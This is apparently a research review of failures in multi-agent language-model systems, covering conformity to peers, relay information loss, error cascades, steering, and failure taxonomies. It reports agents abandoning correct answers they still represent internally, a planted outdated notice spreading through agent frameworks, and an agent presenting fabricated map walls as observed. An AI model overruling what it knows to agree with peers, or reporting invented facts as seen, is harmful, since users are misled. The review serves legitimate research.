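In one experiment, Batra and colleagues described a peer either as a tenured professor or as an ordinary member of the public, and gave it a strong, poor or unknown track record. Qwen represented the peer's status, since a simple classifier could use the model's internal states to tell the professor from the ordinary person fairly well (AUROC 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the model's answer hardly depended on that status. Changing the status moved the adoption margin by only 0.08, compared with 0.56 for changing the track record from poor to strong.

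A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. Batra and colleagues trained detectors for emotions and moral concepts on shuffled labels, which should have made them useless, but some still separated moral questions from factual ones with an AUROC as high as 0.99. Internal states differ by topic, and a detector can pick up that difference instead of the concept it was meant to find.

Failing to decode something also proves little, because the information may still be there. In an early experiment from *Silent Dissent*, a coordinator told an agent which answer letter to report, regardless of the agent's own choice. The researchers then tried to read the agent's own choice from its internal state as it answered. They failed in all 1,000 cases, although they knew that the agent preferred a different letter from the one it was told to report.

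### The premise behind an abandoned answer

The main experiment in *Silent Dissent* therefore looks for a premise that the agent needs but never states. The artifact in this setup is the question. For example, an agent has to complete a sentence about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer Madrid, it has to work out that the country is Spain. Three scripted peers then answer Rome. Just as the agent begins its second answer, the researchers use the Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model's internal state at a given layer would lead it to say. They count a hit if Spain is among the top 100 of the model's at least 128,000 tokens, then subtract the hit rate for an unrelated country from the hit rate for Spain.

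The researchers repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden. The scores below cover only agents that gave in to their peers.

| Model | Gave in (%) | Premise score | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

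Agents that answered Rome often still represented Spain internally. This held even when their own first answer was hidden, so they must have been able to work the premise out again from the question. Forgetting can't explain these cases. They are examples of overruling, in which the model has what it needs for the right answer but gives its peers' answer instead.

The premise did weaken when the models gave in. On the same questions, the score fell to 89% of its value with agreeing peers in Qwen3.5-4B, 52% in Qwen3.6-27B, 28% in Gemma and 6% in Llama. Most of the hits are also weak. If the premise has to be among the top 10 tokens, only Qwen3.5-4B still scores above zero, at 0.12.

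A low score doesn't mean that the agent forgot, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to give a particular answer, the score was 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 in the other three models. An agent that only has to repeat an answer doesn't need to work out the country. Some agents that give in to their peers may likewise copy the answer without going back to the question, which would be closer to poor use than to overruling.

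To test whether the premise could still affect the answer, the researchers added the internal direction for the original country to the states of agents that had given in. In Qwen3.5-4B, this made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases, compared with 8% for an unrelated country. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% and 9%, a difference that could be chance. The intervention did almost nothing in Gemma and Llama, so although the premise could be decoded in Gemma, it had no demonstrated effect on the answer. The researchers chose the best intervention strength after seeing the results, which favors the Qwen figures.

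Similarly, an agent reviewing the contract could represent the one-year condition internally and still write that the buyer may leave at any time. Pasting clause 14 into its prompt again would then add no new information, and a fix would have to change how much weight the agent gives to its peer's claim. The analogy is limited because the experiment used facts the models knew from training, not facts in a document.

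Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 89% of questions when its earlier answer was hidden and on 8% when it was visible, which fits the strong influence that Batra and colleagues found for text under the agent's own label. Showing agents their previous answers may preserve correct readings of an artifact, and presumably incorrect ones too. Llama, however, gave in less often when its answer was hidden.

### Agreement without independence

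If agents join a majority while still representing the premise for another answer, their agreement is worth less than it appears. Batra and colleagues estimated how much less by treating three agents as voters whose errors may be correlated:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness on the same question. Three agents count as three independent voters if they err independently, as 1.5 if $\rho$ is 0.5, and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and groups that only reflected counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

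In Qwen, 90% of debating groups made no further changes after the first round. Since the agents never saw more than one earlier round, an accumulating transcript can't be the reason they lost their independence.

After three rounds, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often in debate than in reflection, by 3.1 percentage points in Qwen, 7.4 in Llama and 3.6 in Gemma. Debate still raised accuracy slightly over the initial majority vote, by 1.2 points in Qwen and Gemma and by a statistically uncertain 0.5 in Llama. When the initial majority was wrong, 76% of debates in both Qwen and Llama ended with all three agents on the majority's wrong answer, compared with 54% in Qwen and 43% in Llama under reflection. A developer who treats unanimity as a sign that the agents have checked the artifact would be misled most often in these cases.

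### Internal states in ten-agent conversations

In *Drift No More*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) generated 200 longer working conversations with ten Qwen3-8B agents in roles such as planner and memory writer. Three frontier models labeled 14,832 turns as coherent or drifted, where drift meant leaving the task, stepping outside the role or using outdated shared information. Human labels matched the models' labels on 89.5% of the 200 turns checked.

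For each turn, researchers compared the agent's internal state in one middle layer with directions derived from written descriptions of the task, the role and the current shared state. The average cosine similarity was 0.81 in coherent turns and 0.43 in drifted ones, and it fell by a similar amount for all three descriptions. In 87% of failures, the similarity had dropped below 0.55 within the two turns before the failure.

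Pramanik and colleagues suggest that the three kinds of drift share one internal cause. The correlation alone is weak support for this, since an agent that writes about the wrong task will have internal states about the wrong task, whatever caused the drift. The timing is more interesting, but a drop in similarity is useful as a warning only to the extent that it rarely occurs without a failure. The measure also does not track the content of an artifact. An agent's state could closely match the description "review the termination terms" while the agent misstates clause 14.

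Their intervention, ATLAS, changes the internal state *h* before the next layer processes it:

$$\tilde{h} = (I + \alpha K)\,h$$

The matrix *K* combines the task, role and shared-state directions, and gives extra weight to directions they have in common. Multiplying *h* by *K* strengthens its components along those directions by at most 15%. After each turn, ATLAS reduces the weight of old shared-state directions by 5% and adds a new one if the conversation has moved on.

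The ATLAS evaluation used EverMemBench, a set of 2,400 questions about long conversations among many people. The scores here are for twelve agents that all use Qwen3-8B.

| System | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Full ATLAS | 54.1 |
| ATLAS without changes to internal states | 52.1 |
| Best competing memory system | 49.3 |
| Descriptions only used to rank retrieved memories | 49.8 |
| Descriptions only repeated in the prompt | 48.9 |
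| Internal states steered in random directions | 47.8 |
| Internal states steered toward the task description only | 46.8 |

ATLAS beat the best competitor by 4.8 points, and by the same margin when all the agents used a 72-billion-parameter model. In the table, steering the internal states accounts for only 2.0 of those points. The rest came from other parts of the system, such as its memory and monitoring. Pramanik and colleagues emphasize how far ATLAS outperforms versions that use prompt reminders or random steering. Both versions scored below the system with no steering, so the comparison makes steering look more useful than it is.

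In a stronger test, removing the task, role and shared-state directions from the internal states lowered performance by 7.2 points, compared with 0.8 for the same number of random directions, so the model does use the task, role and shared-state directions. How ATLAS restores alignment is less clear. It reportedly raised the average similarity by 0.31, but a 15% boost to a state with a similarity of 0.43 would directly raise that similarity only to about 0.48. Most of the recovery would have to come indirectly, for example because better early messages keep later turns aligned.

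Steering an agent's internal state toward the task description alone lowered its score by 5.3 points compared with no steering.

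## Experiments on relays and on the spread of errors between agents

In most of the experiments so far, every agent had the original question, document or image in its prompt. In a relay, only the first agent has it, so later agents can't check what they are told against it. In many systems, each agent has part of the original and depends on messages for the rest.

### What rewriting cannot restore

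A result from information theory, the data-processing inequality, sets a limit on relays: rewriting a message cannot add information about an artifact that the writer cannot see. Let *X* be the artifact and $M_1, M_2, \ldots$ the successive messages. If each agent writes its message from the previous one alone, then

$$I(X; M_{k+1}) \le I(X; M_k)$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures in bits how much a message reduces a reader's uncertainty about the artifact.

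Suppose half of all supply contracts let the buyer terminate only after the first year, and the other half have no such condition. Knowing which kind a contract is gives you one bit of information. If each agent in a relay drops the condition one time in ten and never adds it when it's absent, the first agent's message carries 0.76 bits and the sixth agent's carries 0.34. By then, only 53% of the relays that started with the condition still have it. A reader who sees no condition can't tell whether the contract lacks one or an agent dropped it, and using a better model as the seventh agent wouldn't help.

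The inequality sets only an upper limit on how much information survives. It doesn't determine how fast information disappears, and a perfect copy loses nothing. It also assumes that an agent's only information about the artifact comes from the message, whereas a real agent can use general knowledge to correct a misspelled city name. The inequality no longer applies once a later agent can open the artifact itself.

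### Twelve facts and six agents

Zeng measured how much information a relay loses. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as who owns a ticket, when a task is due or which action is forbidden, all invented so that a model couldn't fill gaps from general knowledge. Six agents in turn restated the whole brief in one of five formats: free prose, prose with an instruction to keep every fact and copy names and numbers exactly, JSON with six fixed fields, subject-predicate-object lines, or key-value pairs. A strong model then answered twelve questions from each message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

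With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the relay model, recall after six agents was at least 97.3% in every format. Most of the loss occurred when the first agent converted the brief. After that, recall kept falling only in free prose, by 0.4 points between the first agent and the sixth. Prose with the precision instruction reached 100% recall and JSON reached 99.8%, and the prose messages were a quarter shorter. In another run, each agent also had to say which part of the brief was most urgent before passing it on. The messages grew by 24% to 53%, but recall hardly changed.

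With Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, recall after six agents ranged from 61% to 82%. Prose with the precision instruction started at 96% after one agent and lost 14.5 points over the next five. JSON started at only 80%, because the model had trouble fitting the brief into the fields, but lost only 4.7 points after that. The fixed fields may give each fact a stable place, although the key-value format was just as hard to write and lost three times as much as JSON. A developer who has to use a weak model in a long chain therefore has to choose between keeping more facts at the first step and losing fewer later, a trade-off that hardly exists with a strong model.

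Zeng then tested whether relays correct errors, again with the small model. After the third agent, a program made two copies of the chain and replaced the owner's name in one with another plausible name. The wrong name remained after the sixth agent in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the right name survived about as often in the unaltered copies. The error did no measurable damage to the other eleven facts.

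This kind of error was the hardest to correct because nothing else in the brief implied who the owner was. Once the right name was gone, no model could have restored it. An error that contradicted another line of the message would have been a better test of whether agents notice mistakes, and Zeng lists that case as untested.

Language-model relays therefore don't necessarily show the "telephone game" effect, in which a message decays as it passes from person to person. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critical audit of 576 simulations of human societies, also supports this conclusion. When the auditors reproduced five such experiments under stricter conditions, message decay was among the effects that vanished or reversed. They were examining the claim that language models behave like people, so the result is only indirect evidence about work tasks.

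### Handoffs that select

Zeng's agents had to pass everything on, whereas most real handoffs, including summaries, drop some of the content. Zeng cites a study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. He explains this by arguing that accuracy collapses only when the model is weak or the stages transform the content. This is plausible, but it rests on comparing studies that used different tasks and models.

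He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, offers a model of the loss when agents report upward through several levels. An agent that receives *b* findings passes on any one of them with probability $C\,b^{-\delta}$. If every agent in a tree with *k* levels receives the same number of findings, the expected number that reach the top out of *N* is

$$Y = C^{k} N^{1-\delta}$$

From the logs of research agents, He estimates that *C* is 0.571 and $\delta$ is 0.34. With 100 findings, a single agent that reads everything would then pass on about 12, two levels of agents about 7, and three levels about 4. Giving each agent a smaller share to read doesn't help, because the benefit of the smaller shares cancels out over the levels and each level adds its own loss. (He argues that extra levels can still be worthwhile, because they expose the top agent to fewer errors.)

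These numbers probably overstate how much useful information disappears. The estimate of *C* comes from 550 searches that returned a single result, and He counted the result as carried forward if the agent's next turn mentioned its address or the distinctive words of its title. An agent that rightly ignored a useless page would count as having lost it. The logs also come from agents working alone, so the figures for several levels are extrapolations.

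### How one false claim spreads through a network

In a group conversation, an agent can see the same mistake in several messages, adopt it and repeat it to the agents it came from. An error cascade is the spread of one agent's mistake to others that reuse it as a premise. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) model these cascades in *From Spark to Fire* much as epidemiologists model an infection.

The model follows one false claim. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent *i* holds the claim at round *t*, meaning that its output states the claim or depends on it. Then

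$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta\,a_{ij}\,s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The value $a_{ij}$ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s messages and 0 otherwise. The parameter $\beta$ is the chance that one message from a peer holding the claim makes the reader adopt it. The parameter $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in a given round for any reason, and is unrelated to He's exponent. The product is the probability that no peer makes the agent adopt the claim, assuming the peers influence it independently.

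While few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies its spread by roughly $1-\delta+\beta\rho(A)$. The claim therefore grows at first if

$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

The matrix *A* collects the $a_{ij}$ values, and its spectral radius $\rho(A)$ is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. In a network where all links run both ways, $\rho(A)$ lies between the average and the maximum number of peers that an agent reads.

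Among four agents with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, whether a claim dies out depends on which agents read one another. If they are in a row and each reads only its immediate neighbors, the spectral radius is 1.62. The left side of the condition is then 0.16, which is less than 0.2, so the claim shrinks by about 4% per round and eventually dies out. If all four read one another, the spectral radius is 3 and the left side is 0.3. The claim then grows by 10% per round at first and settles at a level where each agent has a 31% chance of holding it.

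The condition fails for relays. When each agent reads only the agent before it, the spectral radius is zero, so the condition predicts no growth however large $\beta$ is. But in Zeng's experiment, the wrong name reached the end of most chains. The condition describes how errors circulate, so it is of little use for errors that travel once in a single direction.

Xie and colleagues fitted the full equation to the observed spread of a claim in four types of network. The fitted curves typically missed the observed share of agents holding the claim by 3 to 7 percentage points. They chose $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately for each network to match its curve, so the close fit doesn't show that the model could predict the spread in a new network. The fitted $\delta$ was never above 0.025, which puts any network with two-way links far over the threshold and leaves the threshold itself untested. The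 fitted $\beta$ ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, although $\beta$ is supposed to describe only the agents, while *A* accounts for the effect of the network.

The researchers planted an outdated notice about a data migration in the first agent's instructions. In five of six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some setups with a dedicated reviewer. In the two frameworks where one agent directs the rest, the spread depended heavily on which agent received the notice. It reached the whole system when the directing agent received it, but only 9.7% of the system in one framework and 15.9% in the other when an outer agent did.

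An agent has good reason to trust its own instructions, so these tests are better evidence of how far a trusted claim spreads than of whether agents would abandon a correct reading of a source. Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. Their evidence is that false content had accumulated for 1.0 rounds when the correction came at step 2 and for 3.9 rounds when it came at step 6, but that difference mostly measures how long they waited to make the correction.

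### Chains in which errors shrink

Errors can also fade as agents revise one another's work. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, from DNA to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the prompt and all earlier answers and wrote a new answer. The researchers split the answers into single claims and scored each answer for hallucination from 0 to 1, using reference facts and a judge model. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

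They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Agents corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% wrong and made 7% worse. Another 11% disappeared, and in 4% of cases an agent corrupted or removed something true. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the hallucination score just as correcting it does, which may explain why the score improved while accuracy declined.

The main result is hard to interpret because each position used a different model. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and LLaMA-3-70B always went third, so the fall in the score could simply reflect the change of model. In a separate test of all six orders, the final score was 0.26 to 0.27 when LLaMA went last, 0.29 to 0.30 when DeepSeek-V3 did, and 0.33 to 0.34 when GPT-5.3 did. Much of the improvement therefore depends on which model writes the final answer. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.42 when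 it went first, so reading two earlier answers does seem to have helped it.

These chains had no artifact, but their agents could check a claim about photosynthesis against what they had learned in training. The agents in Zeng's relay had no such knowledge of an invented ticket owner. Jamshidi and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the data-processing inequality, and they don't suggest that a chain of agents would recover a contract term that the first agent dropped.

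### What the 17-fold error amplification measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, report that teams of independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator limit the amplification to 4.4 times. The figures come from 260 combinations of models, team structures and benchmarks. The benchmarks included web research, financial analysis and software repair, and the nine models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

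These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many mistakes the agents made. Kim and colleagues derived them from the tokens in the execution logs, with a single agent set at 1. They also report a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Averaged over the benchmarks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, independent teams 37.0% and coordinated teams 46.3%, so independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as single agents and coordinated teams 1.01 times as often.

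The figure of 17.2 also can't measure a cascade, because the independent agents exchanged no messages. An aggregator joined their outputs without comparing them. In Kim and colleagues' regression of success rates, error amplification had no significant effect once the other measures of coordination were included.

From the same logs, Kim and colleagues also recorded how often agents failed to use something they had already established, which is more relevant to losing an artifact. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24.1% for independent teams, 11.2% for agents that debated with one another and 8.3% for teams with a coordinator. In these tasks, exchanging messages seems to have helped agents retain earlier information.

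### Facts divided among a team

In debates, every agent usually receives the same problem. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead divided the problem among the agents. They built tasks from twelve collections of legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each task, they identified a set of facts that together settle the answer, none of which can be left out. In a payroll-tax task, for example, one of these facts is that George received $5,012.

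Eight models attempted the tasks under three conditions. In the first, a single model received all the needed facts. In the second, a team received the same facts, one per agent. In the third, each agent on the team had to find its fact in a source text it was given. In both team conditions, a coordinator chose who would speak, asked the questions and made the final decision.

Dividing the facts lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points, a drop that Park and colleagues call the communication gap. Putting the facts inside source text lowered it by another 19.9 points, which they call the retrieval gap.

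Each gap has several possible causes. The communication gap includes cases where no agent mentioned a fact, so the coordinator never saw it, and cases where agents reported every fact but the coordinator failed to combine them. The retrieval gap includes facts that an agent overlooked in its text and any harm from irrelevant material that agents brought into the conversation. The tasks may also slightly favor the first condition, because GPT-5.5 had solved each of them at least once with all the needed facts in its prompt.

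### Editing what the decision maker reads

Park and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes by editing finished transcripts, leaving the agents' messages otherwise unchanged. They then had a model that had not taken part in the discussion read the edited transcript and make the final decision again.

One edit added correct synthesis, meaning valid inferences that combine information from the team, but no sentence that directly gave the final answer. Another removed error uptake, meaning sentences in which an agent relied on another agent's earlier mistake, but kept the mistake itself. A GPT-5.5 auditor labeled the sentences. The table shows the change in success rate in percentage points.

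| Agents | Decision maker | Synthesis added | Error uptake removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Same model | +14.6 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | GPT-5.5 | +5.7 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Same model | +17.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | GPT-5.5 | +8.2 | +7.6 |

Adding synthesis helped in every case, but it helped GPT-5.5 less, probably because a stronger model can combine the facts itself. Removing error uptake made a statistically significant difference only for the Qwen3-235B teams. In these conversations, missing inferences seem to have done more harm than reused mistakes. However, the comparison somewhat understates the harm from error cascades. The decision maker could still read the original mistake, so removing error uptake measures only the additional harm from colleagues who built on it.

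The same trade-off affects whether agents should take turns. Teams did better when agents spoke one after another and could build on earlier messages if a Qwen3 model made the decision, but when GPT-5.5 made the decision from the Qwen3 agents' messages, it was better for all the agents to answer at once, without seeing the others' answers.

The largest effect in the study came from deleting messages. It involved 44 tax tasks and three models, Qwen3-32B, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5.5. One agent held all but one of the needed facts, another held the remaining fact, and any other agents held none. All the agents wrote their messages at the same time. Those with facts received them directly and had no source text to search.

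When the agents with no needed fact received source text of their own, the success rate fell from 69.7% to 22.5%. Park and colleagues then kept all the messages fixed, deleted those written by these agents, and had the decision made again:

| Source text for agents with no needed fact | All messages kept | Their messages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| No | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Yes | 21.2% | 68.9% |

Deleting the messages raised success from 21.2% to 68.9% without adding any information. The evidence the other agents had reported was in the transcript both times, so missing evidence can't explain the failures. The decision maker either used that evidence poorly when it was surrounded by extra text, or followed messages that supported a different answer.

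Deleting the messages removes both their length and their claims, so the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of a longer transcript from that of distracting or contradictory content, as Park and colleagues point out. Replacing the messages with neutral filler of the same length, as Batra and colleagues did in their debates, would separate the two. The result also doesn't provide a ready-made remedy, because the researchers knew in advance which agents had nothing useful to contribute, and that information is usually unavailable in a working system.

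When only the agents with needed facts received the source text, the success rate also fell, to 54.8%, even though they still had those facts stated separately. Having more to read can evidently make an agent worse at reporting its evidence.

### Narrow questions and short messages

A coordinator can lose facts by asking for too little. On 59 finance tasks with the two Qwen3 models, teams did better when agents took turns than when a coordinator chose and questioned them, by 17.8 points when each agent had one needed fact and by 31.4 points when one agent had nearly all of them. The coordinator almost always called on the right agents, but it would ask an agent with four facts, for example, about only one of them.

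To test this, Park and colleagues replayed the conversations with the same speakers in the same order and changed only the questions. With the original questions, the advantage of taking turns was 15.5 points larger when one agent held most of the facts. This difference shrank to 5.9 points when the question also listed the topics of the agent's needed facts and told it to report on each. When they replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute", the difference was −5.4 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero. A real coordinator might not know which topics to list, but could use the open invitation without knowing them. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the topic list from that of the instruction to report on each topic.

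Messages can also be too short. In tests with GPT-5.5 on contracts and civil-rights lawsuits, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased the success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Raising it to 256 tokens brought no further gain. Private notes made less difference. Letting agents read more of the earlier transcript didn't consistently help on the lawsuits, the only tasks where Park and colleagues varied how much agents could read. A fact that doesn't fit into a message is lost to any agent that can't see its source, so the first few dozen tokens matter far more than the later ones.

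Park and colleagues trained small models to work in teams and rewarded only the quality of the final decision. With a coordinator, training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on contract tasks from 12.0% to 22.4%, and the coordinator learned to question every agent. It also questioned every agent on merger agreements, which were not part of the training, but the score there rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%.

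Teams without a coordinator improved from 25.5% to 40.8% on finance problems with four agents, after training on finance problems that included none of this type with more than three. More agents took part after training, but in the run that Park and colleagues examined in detail, the share of needed facts that appeared in the transcript stayed at 63.1%. GPT-5.5 did not make detectably better decisions from the transcripts produced after training than from those produced before. Some of the gain probably came from teams reaching a decision where they had previously run out of turns.

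## Failures found in transcripts and in working systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose a failure in advance and set up the conditions for it. Other researchers read transcripts of finished runs, describe what went wrong and sort the descriptions into categories. This can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for, and it gives some idea of how often each one occurs.

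### How researchers turn transcripts into categories

The best-known classification of failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six expert annotators studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak verification.

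The failure modes closest to losing track of the artifact are task derailment, loss of conversation history, and missing or incomplete verification. Loss of history is one way the artifact can be absent, but the other two could occur whether the artifact was absent, poorly used or overruled. In the contract example, an annotator would probably record missing verification in all three cases, because no agent compared the final report with clause 14.

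Which categories apply also depends on how a system is built. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost history, conversation resets and repeated steps occur only when agents share a process, not when each agent holds its own context. That seems too strong, since software can still cut text from an agent's private context. Some failures fit no single mode. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. In one, the later stages of a pipeline gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence, which is clearly inadequate checking. In another, the agents converged on a midpoint, and no mode clearly matched.

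To find out whether coders apply labels consistently, researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 conversations as derailed, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on about 82 by chance, because both leave most conversations unmarked, so kappa is only 0.44.

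MAST's annotators reached a very high agreement score of 0.88. They developed the categories through repeated agreement tests, so the score shows that trained coders can use the labels consistently. It doesn't measure what caused the failures. For example, two coders can agree that nobody checked the contract without knowing whether a check would have changed the report.

### Failed debates compared with successful ones

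*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer taxonomy of failures, based on how agents influence one another. The researchers ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding, mostly with three to seven agents and at most five rounds. The agents were open models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-OSS-120B. Of the 3,543 runs that ended in a wrong answer, they kept the 3,211 with more than one round. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarized each failure and proposed tags, and these tags formed the basis for finer labels under six broad categories.

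Three people then annotated each of 200 failed runs. Before seeing the taxonomy, they described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of those errors matched one of its fine-grained labels. When they later chose from the labels, their choices overlapped by 73%.

Pitre and colleagues found a failure of recovery or correction in 94.9% of the failed debates. This figure is less informative than it seems, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has nearly always failed to correct something. They also coded 500 successful debates to find out which errors distinguish failed debates from successful ones. The last two rows of the table are finer labels within the broad categories.

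| Error | Successful debates (%) | Failed debates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35 | 35 |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39 | 38 |
| Recovery or correction | 37 | 94 |
| Consensus or decision | 51 | 93 |
| Coordination | 14 | 53 |
| Persistent wrong framing | 8 | 60 |
| Premature consensus | 20 | 71 |

Evidence was mishandled in 38% of failed debates and about as often in successful ones, so the failed runs alone cannot show that this error caused the failures. Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. If half of all debates fail, a debate with an evidence error fails 49% of the time, while one with persistent wrong framing fails 88% of the time.

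Even the large gaps should be interpreted with caution, because the two groups were coded differently. The model coded the successes without knowing how the debates had ended, whereas in the original procedure it was told to explain a failure. A reader who knows that the final answer is wrong is more likely to call an agreement premature.

Another part of the same study suggests how much seeing the outcomes could affect the labels. To train a warning system, Pitre and colleagues collected 304 debates in pairs, with one right and one wrong final answer to each question. A model that wasn't shown the outcomes found premature consensus in 134 of the debates, split nearly evenly between those that ended right and those that ended wrong. The definition was somewhat more explicit than before, and the pairing removed differences in difficulty between questions, so seeing the outcomes may not explain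 the whole change. Still, premature consensus may be a much weaker sign of failure than the table suggests.

### Most wrong answers predate the discussion

Pitre and colleagues also compared the majority's first-round answer, given before agents saw each other's messages, with the final answer. Across the six datasets without coding tasks, the majority was right at first but the final answer was wrong in 3.6% of debates. The majority was wrong at first and the final answer was right in 20.7%, and both were wrong in 40.6%. So in about 92% of the debates that ended wrong, the majority was already wrong in the first round.

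The researchers conclude that failures come mainly from poor recovery and consensus, and less from isolated first-round mistakes. Their figures suggest that the two usually occur together, with agents making a mistake in the first round and then failing to correct it in discussion. Cases in which the majority first reads the artifact correctly and then abandons that reading appear to be rare. The exception was ethics questions, where 12.3% of debates went from a right answer to a wrong one and 3.3% went the other way. The study had no reflection control, so some of the changes in both directions may have come from agents revising their answers, not from the debate.

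Giving agents a way to retrieve evidence made a much larger difference. Pitre and colleagues tested agents with and without retrieval on the same multi-passage questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and retrieval cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three to seven agents did not significantly reduce failures.

The retrieval results also show how percentages of failures can mislead. Retrieval made consensus errors less common overall, but they made up a larger share of the failures. For example, if these errors appeared in 80% of failures without retrieval and 90% with it, they would affect about 60 of every 100 debates without retrieval and 33 with it.

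The order of errors doesn't establish what causes them either, as Pitre and colleagues note. After premature consensus, agents ignored a tool's result 2.8 times as often as in comparable debates. But premature consensus also followed ignored tool results more often than usual, and a hard question could cause both.

### Two agents with half a puzzle each

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, coded successes and failures together from the start. They split 32 kinds of puzzle, including mazes, family trees and schedules, so that each of two agents saw only part of the information and neither could find the answer alone. The agents were two copies of the same model and had up to 50 exchanges to agree on a solution. In the comparison run, one agent received the whole puzzle and had one chance to revise its answer. The collaboration tax is the difference in score:

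$$\text{tax} = s_{\text{solo}} - s_{\text{pair}}$$

Across 11 models, including gpt-5, claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, pairs lost on average 28% of the solo score. The weakest models lost about half. Losses were largest on spatial puzzles and smallest on puzzles about satisfying constraints, where claude-sonnet-4-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs.

In another control, a single agent received both partial views and had to combine them without conversation. It kept 93% to 99% of the solo score, so the models could merge the two views. Between 80% and 86% of the loss arose only when they had to do so by exchanging messages.

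To find out where the conversations went wrong, Sun and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini describe 700 failures in free text. They grouped the descriptions into 16 themes and then into four stages of conversation. A separate model answered one yes-or-no question per stage for every conversation. As a check, four experts coded 100 conversations without knowing the scores or the models. The agreement figures are kappa values.

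| Stage | Question | Among experts | Model and expert majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Does every claim trace back to information from one of the agents? | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Querying | Did an agent ask its partner for a specific fact? | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Integration | Did an agent set out the facts from both views before the decisive claim? | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Re-derivation | Did the receiving agent recompute the answer before the end? | 0.57 | 0.51 |

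The experts agreed least about grounding, the stage most closely related to staying faithful to the artifact. The number of invented values a reader finds in a long argument depends on how strict the reader is, whereas whether an agent asked a question is fairly easy to see.

### A false map from start to finish

One conversation between two copies of claude-sonnet-4-5 shows how a false belief can persist after a careful check. The agents had to find a route across a seven-by-seven street map, from (0,0) to (6,6). Agent 1's map showed one-way streets but no walls, so all their information about walls had to come from Agent 2.

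One agent asked what the right half looked like. In the second turn, before Agent 1 had given any usable coordinates, Agent 2 wrote out a combined map and listed eight walls that it said it could see. Six were in the wrong place because Agent 2 had swapped rows and columns. For example, it listed the wall at (3,1) as (1,3) and the wall at (2,4) as (4,2). The swap did not affect the other two, at (1,1) and (3,3).

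Agent 1 corrected some coordinates in the third turn but didn't question the walls, which it had no way to check. The agents then verified the route step by step against the shared map, so the route they agreed on was based on the false walls.

Sun and colleagues classify this as a grounding failure and call the walls fabricated. Agent 2 had the true positions in its prompt, so this is also a case of an artifact that was present but misread. Agent 1 did not have that information. Rechecking the route couldn't help because both agents were checking it against the transcript. Only Agent 2 could have found the mistake, by comparing its list with its own map.

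Asking agents to cite their sources might not have helped either. Agent 2 presented the walls as things it had seen, which is the kind of citation the instruction would produce.

### Why integration predicted the loss best

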